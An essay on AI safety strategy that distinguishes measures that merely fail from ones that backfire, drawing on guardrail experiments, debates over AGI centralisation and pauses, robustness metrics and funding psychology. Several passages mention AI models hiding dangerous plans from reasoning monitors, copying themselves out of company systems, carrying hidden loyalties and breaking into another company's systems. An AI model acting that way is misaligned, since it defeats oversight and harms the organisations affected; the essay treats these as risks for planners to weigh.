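|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a false identity | −95% | −99% | −96% | −90% | −96% | −100% | −100% |
| Repeating false claims from the prompt | +39% | +15% | +135% | +37% | 0% | +38% | +42% |
| Being swayed by emotional wording | −4% | −28% | +70% | +18% | −21% | −96% | −76% |
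| Drifting towards a biased view in a long conversation | −6% | −25% | −6% | −84% | −10% | −7% | −20% |

The guardrail almost eliminated false identities, but six of the seven models repeated more false claims. For GPT-4.1-nano, the share rose from 57% to 79%. Aydin suspects that the models couldn't follow the instruction to verify a claim because they could check it only against a prompt that contained the falsehood. A model asked to state its true role needs no outside source, which would explain why that instruction worked so well. Aydin did not test this explanation directly.

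The figures for false claims may also exaggerate the harm. The score was the share of planted claims that a model echoed, and a model told to verify a claim may well repeat it before rejecting it. If the scoring did not separate claims repeated and rejected from claims accepted, some of the increase reflects more careful answers. The paper also gives two different figures for Mistral's increase, from 30% to 71% in one place and from 40% to 88% in another, though the share more than doubles in both. Aydin tried only one wording of the guardrail for each weakness, so a better wording might remove some of the reversals.

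### Centralising AI development

No government can run its AI policy twice and compare the results, so claims that a policy would reverse rest mainly on argument. One such claim is about the proposal to merge the leading Western AI companies into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.

The case for merging AGI projects is that rivals have a reason to neglect safety in order to finish first. Each extra project also gives somebody another chance to build a system with dangerous goals. The case against is that one project would hold far more power than any single company does now. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a merger would remove the competitors best able to expose misconduct, and would give the project less reason to share its best systems. That could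 make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that careless rivals create a 10% risk of catastrophe and that a merger cuts this to 4%. If the project's leaders are well supervised, the chance that they abuse their power might be 1%, and the merger's direct effect is to lower the total risk by 5 points. If they answer to nobody, that chance might be 12%, and the direct effect is to raise the total risk by 6 points. The merger puts a few people in charge in both scenarios, and whether it lowers or raises risk depends on who they are and what can stop them.

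Supporters of a single project can design it with checks and balances, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought doubts that these would last, because competing companies have to offer access to survive, whereas a single project could change its policy. *AI centralization and the one ring* also warns about concentrated power, but concedes that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Forethought's later proposal, *An international project to develop AGI*, favours an international monopoly on AGI, provided that it also stops the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

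A merger could change the result again by prompting China to centralise too, or to try harder to steal the project's models. These reactions fall outside the merger's direct effect, but they are a large part of why Forethought says it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall. It tentatively guesses that centralising would do more harm than good.

### Slowing down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of AI development. They fear that AI will soon automate AI research and that capabilities will then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. A slower pace would give society time to improve security and oversight.

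Whether slowing down lowers the risk depends first on who slows down. If only the most careful developer does, its rivals can overtake it without changing their plans, and a less careful developer then has the most advanced AI. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* summarises a version of this objection, then disputes much of the case around it. Leicht expects politics to produce a "second best" pause by one country alone, and thinks this would be worse than no pause. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, likewise said in September 2026 that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. The Chinese experts in the article saw the American calls for restraint as another attempt to contain China, which suggests that a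 joint slowdown would be hard to negotiate.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the assumption that a country should race no matter what its rivals do. They argue that racing endangers even the winner, because hurried developers may lose control of their AI and a rival that fears domination may start a war to avoid it. They accept that racing might be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. But they think a country can influence whether its rivals race through cooperation and deterrence, so it should not treat the race as inevitable.

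Whether a pause helps or harms also depends on what continues during it. If developers stop training large models but chips and training methods keep improving, they can make a sudden leap when the pause ends. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate about pausing AI, calls this a "compute overhang". Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency from better methods. At that rate, two years of improvement would make the same computing 36 times as effective, before counting any new chips. *AI pause will likely backfire* attributes almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to sudden jumps, so on that view a pause that ended abruptly would reverse. The jump would be smaller if the pause also restricted the experiments researchers need to improve their methods, or if it ended gradually.

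Slowing AI development can also collapse as a safety measure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing the argument that safety research depends on having advanced AI, because findings about weak models may not apply to stronger ones and strong models can do some of the research. If so, a slowdown delays safety research as well as the danger, and gains little.

A slowdown would also collapse if nobody carried it out. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warns that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

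### Predicting which way a measure will fail

Two questions help to predict whether a measure will collapse or reverse. Both apply to the scenario in which its main assumption is false.

- Does the measure still act, or does it merely wait?
- Does it move power, information or incentives from one group to another?

A measure that waits and changes none of these things will probably collapse rather than reverse, because it has no effect in either direction. A measure that acts, or that changes any of these things, could reverse. The table applies the question of whether a measure acts to a computing threshold and to the experiments.

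| Measure | False assumption | Does it still act? | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's computing threshold | Dangerous models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train | No | Collapse | Partial collapse |
| Interrupting an agent | The agent was about to fail | Yes | Reversal | Reversal |
| Safety instruction in Japanese | It works as it does in English | Yes | Reversal | Reversal in one model, no clear effect in two |
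| Guardrail against false claims | The model can check the claim | Yes | Reversal | Reversal in six of seven models |
| Guardrail against drifting views | The model can correct its own drift | Yes | Reversal | Small improvement in six models, large in one |

The prediction in the last row is clearly wrong. The guardrail gave the models an instruction, as the one against false claims did, yet no model got worse and most barely changed. A measure that acts can reverse, but its action can also be too weak to matter. The question is therefore better at identifying measures that won't reverse than those that will.

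The question about power, information and incentives is more useful for policies. Centralisation moves power to the project's leaders, who keep it even if they turn out to be untrustworthy. A slowdown by one country moves power to its rivals. Information can matter even when a measure seems passive. A rule that makes companies describe their security to a regulator may do nothing for years, but anyone who hacks the regulator gets a guide to every company's defences. Incentives mostly do harm through people's reactions to a measure, which are not part of its direct effect.

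When a measure might reverse, the next step is a trial. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without interruptions before deploying a critic, and Aydin wants developers to test each guardrail on each model. Such trials can be less precise than they look, because an agent that completes 11% of its tasks succeeds only five or six times in a run of 50, and the spoiling rate d has to be estimated from those few successes. Repeating the run and allowing a wide safety margin both help.

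Governments can't run a small trial of centralisation, so it matters more whether they could undo it. Breaking up a centralised project would require the consent of the people it had made powerful, or enough force to overrule them. A pause is easier to cancel, but if the overhang argument is right, the harm comes when the pause ends.

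## Why can a measure that collapses still be called robust?

People who recommend an AI safety measure often call it "robust". Some mean that it is unlikely to do harm, whatever happens, and others mean that it will keep working when circumstances change. A measure that reverses isn't robust in either sense. A measure that collapses stops working but does no harm, so people who care mainly about harm can still call it robust.

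The simplest version of the harm standard is the *sign test*, which counts a measure as robust if it does no net harm in any scenario the planner considers. The result depends only on whether the direct effect is negative, not on its size. California's computing threshold would pass, even though it misses most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Much of the discussion of robustness in AI safety comes close to the sign test, though few writers state it so bluntly.

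### Robust as unlikely to do harm

DiGiovanni defines robustness more carefully in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025). An intervention is robust to the extent that the argument for its doing more good than harm does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, most notably undiscovered ways it could backfire.

The definition of robustness has two parts. *Outcome robustness* means that changing a quantity in the intended direction, such as lowering the chance that AI takes control from humans, makes the world better overall. *Implementation robustness* means that the intervention changes that quantity in the intended direction and has no side effects that outweigh the benefit.

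Outcome robustness and implementation robustness can each fail without the other. DiGiovanni doubts that human expansion into space would clearly be better than expansion by an AI with the wrong goals, since either could go well or badly in so many ways. If that doubt is justified, preventing an AI takeover lacks outcome robustness, at least for someone who cares about the very distant future. Implementation robustness fails if safety work makes AI companies complacent and so raises the chance of a takeover. It also fails if the work lowers that chance but makes extinction more likely by another route, such as a war between great powers with new weapons.

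All of these failures are harms. The definition leaves some room for collapse, because a collapsed measure no longer changes the quantity in the intended direction. A measure that achieved nothing in any scenario would do no net good, so it would not be robust in DiGiovanni's sense. But a measure that collapses in most scenarios may still work in one. In *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, a forum discussion from July 2026, DiGiovanni explained that the verdict that has to hold up is that an intervention is positive "in expectation", meaning on average, with each possibility weighted by its likelihood. Suppose a measure removes 10 points of risk in one scenario and has no effect in any other. If that scenario has a one-in-a-million chance, the average benefit is only a hundred-thousandth of a point, but it is still positive, so we can be confident of the verdict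 without a good estimate of the chance.

In *What to do about near term cluelessness in animal welfare*, an essay about charities that help animals, DiGiovanni grants that people care about cost-effectiveness and not only about doing better than inaction. DiGiovanni still uses "better than inaction" as the standard, because an intervention that looks very cost-effective may prove on closer inspection to be no better than doing nothing.

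A conversation about how often AI safety work succeeds also turned mostly to harm. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview from October 2025, the host Rob Wiblin asked whether anyone could be confident that a single project was at least 60% likely to be positive and 40% likely to be "neutral or harmful", or whether the odds were closer to 51 and 49. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thought they were "worse than 51/49" for people who hope to improve the very long-run future. Nearly all the reasons Karnofsky gave were ways the work could do harm. For example, research on aligning AI (making it pursue the goals people intend) might help a malicious group use it, or might give everyone a false sense of security.

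In one of Karnofsky's examples, a research project might win people over to an approach that fails, when the approach they dropped would have worked. The failed approach adds no risk of its own, so its direct effect is zero and the loss is an opportunity cost, not a reversal. Karnofsky noticed the loss, but only by counting it as "tremendous harm". Wiblin thought almost all of this work would probably turn out not to matter, then set those outcomes aside and asked whether the rest was more likely to help or hurt.

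*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), an essay co-written by Luc Brinkman, drops the neutral outcomes from the remark altogether. It opens by attributing to Karnofsky the view that there is a 49% chance of making things worse. If 90% of projects made no difference and the rest split 51 to 49 between helping and harming, the chance of doing harm would be only 4.9%.

The essay also describes "hidden failure", which is close to collapse. A project can have users, citations and funding without lowering the risk, and the people running it may never find out. The essay treats impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness, so a tool with no effectiveness has no impact even if every AI company uses it. Unlike low adoption, low effectiveness is hard to spot. So people in the field recognise that work can be worthless, but they seldom mean this when they question whether a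 measure is robust.

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) gives eight ways these efforts could do harm, and uselessness alone is not one of them. Bad regulation could make things worse, activists could turn people against the cause, and safety research could speed up AI development. Attempts to control AI systems could make the systems hostile, or could wrong them if they have interests. The list does include "insufficiently useful work", but only because such work might make people feel safer than they are or help companies look responsible.

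That is reasonable for a list with "net negative" in its title. In the comments, one reader suggested that AI safety may have drawn talent and money away from more valuable things. Schmied agreed that this was a factor but doubted that it was a major one, because AI is so important. AI's importance is a reason to fund AI safety rather than, say, malaria work, but it doesn't help someone choose between two AI safety projects, and it makes choosing a useless one a more serious mistake.

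Even people who disagree about the basic nature of AI tend to argue over whether safety measures do harm. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects some of the assumptions behind the usual idea of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that measures to keep powerful AI in few hands are harmful rather than pointless, because they make society less resilient and so "increase the very risks they are intended to defend against".

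Wei Dai, quoted in DiGiovanni's collection of remarks about backfire, *Quotes*, comes closer to considering both failures. Wei Dai argues that company leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem, so solving the visible problems brings the release forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. Wei Dai concludes that work on the visible problems has "low or even negative expected value". "Low" matters as much as "negative" here, because work on visible problems takes time away from obscure ones.

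### Robust as still working

When the 80,000 Hours interview turned to particular projects, Karnofsky did consider whether measures keep working. Suppose ten AI companies have similar models, and three make theirs impossible to steal. A government that wants a model will steal one from the other seven, so the protection achieves very little until all ten have it. Now suppose an attacker has sabotaged seven of the ten companies, perhaps by giving their models hidden loyalties, but the other three kept the attacker out. The world then has three trustworthy sources of AI instead of none.

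Neither kind of security does harm in this example, so both pass the sign test. But if only a few companies adopt them, protection against theft collapses, while protection against sabotage still partly works. A planner choosing between them needs a standard that distinguishes the two.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) uses such a standard, under which robustness concerns whether policies and institutions "continue to function when underlying assumptions fail". Mengesha applies it to the safety policies of leading AI companies, which set out the test results that would make a company add safeguards or hold a model back. These policies can work well inside one company, but they rest on the assumption that prevention will succeed, and they contain no clear plan for some cases in which it doesn't. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's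 systems but fail to improve itself further, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it was. A cyberattack might also disable a biology laboratory's safety procedures, which would fall between policies for cyberattacks and policies for biological risks.

None of these gaps makes a company's policy harmful. A policy with no useful response to either event would pass the sign test but fail Mengesha's standard.

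Mengesha blames planning that begins with a forecast. If people can't agree on the forecast, they can't agree on a plan, and if they do agree, they may become overconfident and the plan may fail in a different future. Mengesha instead recommends Robust Decision Making, a method described in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013). Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each with a different plausible future, and look for the conditions in which a plan performs badly. They can then revise the plan and test it again. This search would find a future in which the plan achieves nothing as readily as one in which it does damage.

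There is no trustworthy computer model of how AI will develop, so Mengesha proposes a simpler exercise. An independent panel would keep a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Reviewers would then look for gaps. The exercise could still miss a collapse if the library left out the scenario that mattered, or if an organisation filed a plan it couldn't carry out. Mengesha acknowledges both problems and warns that participants might treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation.

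### Four ways to score the same options

Engineers who plan dams, reservoirs and flood defences have developed formal measures of robustness. They often face *deep uncertainty*, in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree, how the system works or how likely each future is. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compares eleven measures and explains why the best plan can depend on which one is used. Each measure turns a plan's results across many scenarios into a single score. Some use the results themselves, some use regret, and some use only whether each result meets a minimum. They also differ in whether they include every scenario or just the extreme ones.

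An invented example shows how four of these measures treat collapse and reversal. A planner can afford only one of three equally priced safety measures, or can do nothing. The columns for scenarios A, B and C show how many percentage points of risk each option removes, so a negative number means the option adds risk.

| Option | A | B | C | Sign test | Worst result | Largest regret | Average | Scenarios with at least 3 points |
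|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow | 10 | 0 | 0 | Pass | 0 | 9 | 3.33 | 1 |
| Modest | 4 | 4 | 3 | Pass | 3 | 6 | 3.67 | 3 |
| Strong | 9 | 9 | −6 | Fail | −6 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Narrow resembles testing models before release, and Strong resembles merging the leading AI projects. Modest never removes much risk but works everywhere.

The sign test rejects only Strong. It can't help the planner choose among the other three, one of which is Nothing. Doing nothing always passes the test, so the test never rejects a measure for being ineffective.

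**Maximin** picks the option whose worst result is best. Modest wins because it removes at least 3 points in every scenario. Unlike the sign test, maximin penalises Narrow for collapsing, but so heavily that Narrow ties with Nothing. Both have a worst result of 0, even though Narrow is 10 points better in A and no worse in B or C. McPhail and colleagues place maximin among the most risk-averse measures because it considers only the worst case.

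**Minimax regret** picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best available results are 10 in A (from Narrow), 9 in B (from Strong) and 3 in C (from Modest).

| Option | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Narrow | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Modest | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Strong | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Modest wins again, and Narrow and Strong tie with a largest regret of 9 points each. Narrow's 9 comes from scenario B, where it collapses and Strong would have removed 9 points of risk. Strong's 9 comes from scenario C, where it adds 6 points and Modest would have removed 3. Narrow's collapse therefore counts as much as Strong's reversal, although Narrow passes the sign test and Strong fails it. The tie depends on the invented numbers. If Strong added 8 points in C instead of 6, its largest regret would be 11, and its reversal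 would count for more than Narrow's collapse.

Strong narrowly wins on the **equal-weight average**, with 4 points to Modest's 3.67. This average penalises collapse, because every zero lowers it, but it also lets Strong's gains in A and B offset its harm in C. The result depends on how the planner divides the future into scenarios. If the planner split C into two scenarios with the same results, Strong's average would fall to 1.5 and Modest's only to 3.5. If people could agree on how probable each scenario is, those probabilities would settle how much each should count.

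**Satisficing.** The planner sets a minimum acceptable result and counts the scenarios in which each option reaches it. With a floor of 3 points, Modest passes in all three scenarios, Strong in two and Narrow in one. Raising the floor to 5 moves Modest from first to last, because it no longer passes in any scenario, while Strong still passes in two and Narrow in one.

The sign test is a form of satisficing in which the planner sets the floor at zero and requires every scenario to reach it. That floor is too low. A collapsed measure removes zero points, so it passes, but it would fail if the floor were any higher.

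McPhail and colleagues found that two measures are most likely to agree when one plan beats another in every scenario. Modest beats Nothing in A, B and C, so all four measures rank it higher. Strong beats Modest in two scenarios and loses badly in the third, so the ranking depends on the measure.

The right measure of robustness also depends on the decision. McPhail and colleagues recommend satisficing when the plan has to meet a fixed requirement, such as supplying a city with water, and regret when the planner worries about paying for infrastructure that nobody will need. They also expect planners to prefer more risk-averse measures of robustness when failure would be more severe. By their reasoning, regret suits a government or company that can afford only one AI safety measure, because it shows how much worse the wrong choice would perform than the best one. A floor suits a planner who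 needs to keep risk below some limit.

### In defence of the sign test

The sign test is easier to defend than the table suggests. One argument for it is that some harm is irreversible. A government that wastes a year's budget on a useless measure can try something else next year, but it can't undo a catastrophe. A second argument, from the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Counterproductive altruism*, is that a class of interventions can do harm overall even if almost every intervention in it does good. If 99 projects each remove 1 point of risk and the hundredth adds 120, the hundred together add 21 points. Rejecting the one dangerous project would then do more good than ranking the other 99.

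This argument weighs heavily against Strong, but it does not favour Narrow over Modest. A catastrophe is just as irreversible when a useless measure fails to prevent it. In scenario B, choosing Narrow leaves 4 points of risk that Modest would have removed, and if the catastrophe then happens, there may be no budget next year.

A moral argument for the sign test is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If a planner chooses Strong and scenario C comes about, the planner has created a danger that the people facing it may never have agreed to, whereas if the planner chooses Narrow and B comes about, the danger was already there. Many people would accept a lower average to avoid imposing new risks on others, and this is a good reason to reject Strong despite its average of 4.

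But Modest imposes no new risks either, so the duty not to harm does not help us choose between Modest and Narrow. The duty is also harder to apply to an AI company than to a bystander. If a company builds a dangerous model and relies on a safeguard that collapses, the company has helped cause the resulting harm, even though the safeguard made nothing worse.

The hardest argument to answer concerns alternatives that nobody has thought of. To calculate regret, a planner has to know what the best option would have achieved, but the list of options is never complete, although it always includes doing nothing. In the table, if nobody had thought of Strong, the best available result in B would be 4 instead of 9. The largest regret for Narrow would then fall from 9 to 4, while Modest's would stay at 6, so minimax regret would pick Narrow, which collapses in two of the three scenarios. The same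 happens if the planner takes the apparently cautious approach of using the sign test to rule out Strong, then comparing the remaining options by regret.

The size of an effect can also be so uncertain that we don't know whether the effect is good or bad. In *What to do about near term cluelessness in animal welfare*, DiGiovanni imagines a reform that improves the lives of farmed chickens but raises the price of chicken, so people eat more fish and shrimp. With favourable guesses, the reform removes 30% of the chickens' suffering and adds 0.5% in fish and shrimp, a net reduction of 29.5%. With unfavourable guesses, it removes 5% and adds 25%, a net increase of 20%. Ranking such a reform against alternatives would be premature until we know whether it helps.

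People disagree about how often undiscovered harms take them by surprise. In the discussion of sign flips, a critic named Ben argued that many supposed surprises were known risks that people had misjudged. For example, by 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to a harmful technology, and critics were soon applying the idea to AI safety groups. DiGiovanni replied that people had known about such risks only in outline, and gave them too little weight because they hadn't worked out how the harm would come about.

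If DiGiovanni is right, the sign test becomes very hard to pass. Almost any measure that changes the world could do net harm in some scenario, so a planner who considered enough scenarios would reject nearly everything. The measures most likely to pass are those that change very little or take effect only under a condition that never arises. These are also the measures most prone to collapse, so a strict sign test tends to select for collapse as well as failing to detect it.

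The argument from unknown alternatives is also weaker than it seems, because a planner who has thought only of Narrow and Modest can still see that Modest removes 4 more points in B and 3 more in C. DiGiovanni accepts that inaction is not a special baseline. In one of the essay's examples, a welfare reform has a value somewhere between −1 and 1, doing nothing has a value of 0, and blocking new factory farms has a value of 0.5. Blocking the farms is clearly better than doing nothing, but neither option is clearly better or worse than the reform. DiGiovanni suggests preferring an option according to how much better it is than *each* alternative, including inaction.

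Satisficing avoids the problem of the incomplete list because a floor does not depend on which other options the planner has thought of. A planner could keep the sign test as a safeguard against harm and also require, for example, that an option remove at least 3 points of risk in most scenarios. In the table, Strong fails the sign test, Nothing and Narrow fail the 3-point floor, and only Modest passes both. No option would pass a 5-point floor. A planner could sensibly set the floor at what the same budget could reliably achieve elsewhere. This requires estimating opportunity cost, which experiments suggest people often overlook unless reminded.

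## Why is the cost of a worthless measure easy to overlook?

Suppose an AI company's safety team has enough staff and computing power for one project next year. It could build a monitor that reads its models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, or it could improve containment so that a model under test can't reach the internet or anyone else's systems. Only the monitor depends on the written reasoning being honest. The invented numbers below show how many percentage points of risk each project removes.

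| Scenario | Monitor | Containment | Monitor minus containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning is honest | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Written reasoning hides dangerous plans | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The opportunity cost of the monitor is 3 points in both rows, because containment would have removed 3 points either way. The monitor removes 8 points in the first row and none in the second. The company's accounts won't show this difference, because they list salaries and computing, which come to the same total whichever project the team picks.

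If the reasoning is honest with probability p, the monitor removes 8p points on average and containment removes 3, so the monitor is better only if p is above 37.5%. A team that forgets about containment will compare 8p with zero and approve the monitor even if p is 5%.

### Reminding people that money has other uses

Researchers can test whether people forget the alternatives by reminding some of them and seeing whether their choices change. In *Opportunity cost neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) asked people whether they would buy something, such as a DVD for $14.99. For some participants, the option not to buy included a note about keeping the money for other purchases. Everyone knows that unspent money can buy something else, yet the note cut the share of buyers from 75% to 55% in one experiment and from 73% to 37% in another.

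Later experiments found a much smaller effect. A meta-analysis of 39 experiments with 12,093 participants, including the 2009 experiments, found an average effect of d = 0.22, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The odds of choosing the alternative rose by a factor of 1.48. A reminder with that effect would cut purchases from 73% to about 65%, which is well above 37%. The 2009 experiments were outliers, and without them the average drops to 0.16.

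A reminder may work partly by hinting that the experimenter disapproves of the purchase, which would make the method overstate neglect. The method can also understate it, because people who read the reminder and still give no thought to the alternatives look the same in the data as people who had considered them all along. Most of the choices were also hypothetical.

The experiment most relevant to AI policy is about health spending. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, tested 957 people, some from the Swedish public and some international experts on setting health care priorities. Participants acting as policymakers were six to ten percentage points less likely to invest in a public health programme when reminded that the money could fund other health programmes. The reminder affected the experts too, which matters because experts make many of the decisions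 about AI safety.

The wider evidence on policy is mixed. Another of their studies, on rationing health care, found no effect, while other researchers found quite a large one for criminal sentences. Persson and Tinghög also did not confirm the effect for private purchases, where younger participants showed it and older ones showed the opposite. People probably do neglect opportunity costs in public decisions, but only modestly, and more on some subjects than others.

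### Harm done and help withheld

People also tend to judge harm more severely when someone causes it by acting than when they let it happen. Psychologists call this *omission bias*. Sunderrajan (2021), in *Are actions better than inactions*, gives the example of preferring to withhold the truth rather than lie, and notes that people often regret a bad result more if they caused it by acting.

The finding has held up fairly well. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a 1991 experiment. The 313 participants in the replication also rated harm as more immoral when it came from an action than from an omission. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* compared acts with omissions for twelve offences, and participants judged the omission less wrong in eleven. For euthanasia, they recommended an average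 of 15 months in prison for the act and 10 for the omission. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples and found a moderate average effect of 0.45 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and some tests pointed to publication bias.

The omission effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, a laboratory experiment on generosity, found no omission effect in what people chose. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people dividing money were more likely to leave a selfish default in place when somebody else could punish them. So an official who does not share the bias may still act on it to avoid blame from the public or a parliamentary committee.

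A collapse leaves an existing danger in place, while a reversal adds to it. Omission bias would therefore make the collapse look more forgivable even if both mistakes had the same regret, as in the earlier example, where it was 9 points for each.

A useless measure may even earn its planner some credit. Sunderrajan describes a second tendency, in which people prefer action to inaction when they expect a good result, perhaps because they look forward to feeling proud of it. Someone who funds a safety test that cannot work has visibly done something about AI risk, and if a disaster follows, the test didn't cause it. Applying this tendency to funders is speculative, because the experiments compared acting with not acting, whereas a funder usually compares one action with another.

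### Nothing to investigate, and nobody keen to mention it

A harmful event gives investigators something to examine. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated the breach, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Nobody is likely to investigate the containment project that a team never started. If a disaster happens, investigators will probably ask why the monitor missed it, and they could easily recommend a better monitor without asking what else the team might have built.

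The nearest evidence for this explanation again comes from health care. In *The psychology of opportunity costs* (2021), a summary from the Swedish research institute SNS, Tinghög argues that fear of making mistakes often drives public decisions, and that people favour the option they can most easily justify. He adds that decision-makers rarely talk openly about other uses of the money when the subject is patient safety or reducing risk. If the same is true of AI, calling something a safety measure may keep people from making the necessary comparison with other uses of the money. But this is Tinghög's interpretation, and his experiments tested reminders, not whether the lack of an investigation causes people to neglect those alternatives.

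Advocates also have a reason to claim that their measure will be useful in many futures. An applicant seeking money for the monitor can honestly write that it detects dangerous plans, but could lose the grant by adding that it will detect none once models learn to hide their reasoning. This explanation rests on ordinary incentives, and none of the experiments above tested it. METR is one counterexample. It evaluates AI models, yet it published the argument that tests before release do little about theft or internal misuse. Funders could weaken the incentive by asking every applicant to describe a plausible future in which the project achieves nothing, and treating a blank answer as a bad sign.

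### Planning only for the worlds where the work matters

Researchers may also ignore the possibility of collapse on purpose. A member of the monitoring team might say, "If the models hide their reasoning, our work is useless whatever we do, so let's assume they don't." Card players who are losing reason the same way when they plan as if they will draw the one card that could still win them the game.

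There is a sound version of this argument. Suppose the team has already committed to the monitor and is choosing between two designs, which remove x and y points of risk if the reasoning is honest. Both remove nothing if it isn't. The average advantage of the first design is

p(x − y) + (1 − p)(0 − 0) = p(x − y).

If there is any chance that the reasoning is honest, the better design is the one that does better when the reasoning is honest. The team doesn't need to know how likely honest reasoning is, because a planner can ignore any scenario in which every available option does equally well.

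The argument breaks down when one of the options still works in the scenario that the team ignores. For the choice between the monitor and containment, the average advantage of the monitor is

p(8 − 3) + (1 − p)(0 − 3) = 8p − 3.

Dropping the second term leaves 5p, which is positive for any p above zero, so the monitor always appears better than containment. But if p is 20%, the monitor removes 1.6 points on average and containment removes 3. The team has wrongly assumed that if its project makes no difference, choosing that project makes no difference either.

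This mistake also stops the team from learning. Reports that advanced models hide their reasoning should lower p and, at some point, change the decision, but they can't change it if the team has agreed to consider only the world in which the reports are false.

The problem grows when a project depends on several assumptions. A monitor may help only if the model's reasoning is honest, staff take alerts seriously and managers are willing to stop a model. If each condition has an independent 60% chance of holding, all three hold only about 22% of the time. A researcher who accepts the assumptions one at a time may never notice how unlikely they are to all be true.

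Specialisation is a reasonable defence of the habit. An expert on monitoring might be bad at containment and remove only 1 point of risk by working on it, so the monitor is the better choice whenever p is above 12.5%. A field with many teams can also have each one prepare for a different future. But then a funder or research director needs the probabilities that the teams have been ignoring to decide how many teams to assign to each future. The arithmetic doesn't show how often researchers make the mistake.

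### Do AI safety funders overlook collapse?

None of the experiments on reminders or omissions tested AI safety funders or researchers as a group, so they don't measure how often these people overlook collapse. The claim that funders and researchers overlook it is an extrapolation from results for shoppers, members of the public and health experts.

There is some evidence against this. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Austin Chen, 2026) lists questions written for a strategy summit that October. The first is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value or revenue, say 80% within two years, and how badly this would hurt AI safety funding. One commenter suggested that the loss might not matter much, because money would be worth much less in that world. Another wanted to work out what the new challenge would be. Both had noticed that a crash could change what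 funding is worth as well as how much of it there is. The second comment is more useful, because money that is worth less on average might still be worth a lot to the projects the new situation calls for.

Other people in the field have also considered that projects may be useless. Brinkman's essay described "hidden failure", Wiblin expected almost all projects to make no difference, and a cost-effectiveness model from the research organisation Rethink Priorities gives "no effect" a high probability. But people who write essays and build models may be unusually reflective, and people who notice that projects can be worthless may still not turn one down for that reason.

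A cheap, direct test of whether grantmakers overlook this cost would be to show them real proposals with a sentence or scenario added to some copies. Some would name another project that the same money could fund, and others would describe how the proposal could achieve nothing. If these additions barely changed approval rates, grantmakers were probably already considering both possibilities.

### What is scarce in 2026?

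The loss from a worthless project depends on which of the resources it uses are hard to replace. Money may be getting easier to find. Stan estimated that the next wave of AI safety funding would be $40 billion a year, enough for more than a thousand grants the size of the $36 million one that supports Redwood Research. That funding depended on two stock market listings, and Austin Chen noted in November that Anthropic had since gone public. A crash in AI shares could still reduce the amount.

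Some kinds of research labour have also become much cheaper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery of the user. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, training the model for about half an hour at a time, and sharing their scores. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the ten problems from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

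An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher $150. At those rates, running five agents for the full 48 hours cost $960, excluding the processors that train the models, while one person's eight-hour day costs $1,200. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. But trying many methods is also the practical advantage of cheap labour, since a team that can afford 150 attempts loses very little when one of them is worthless.

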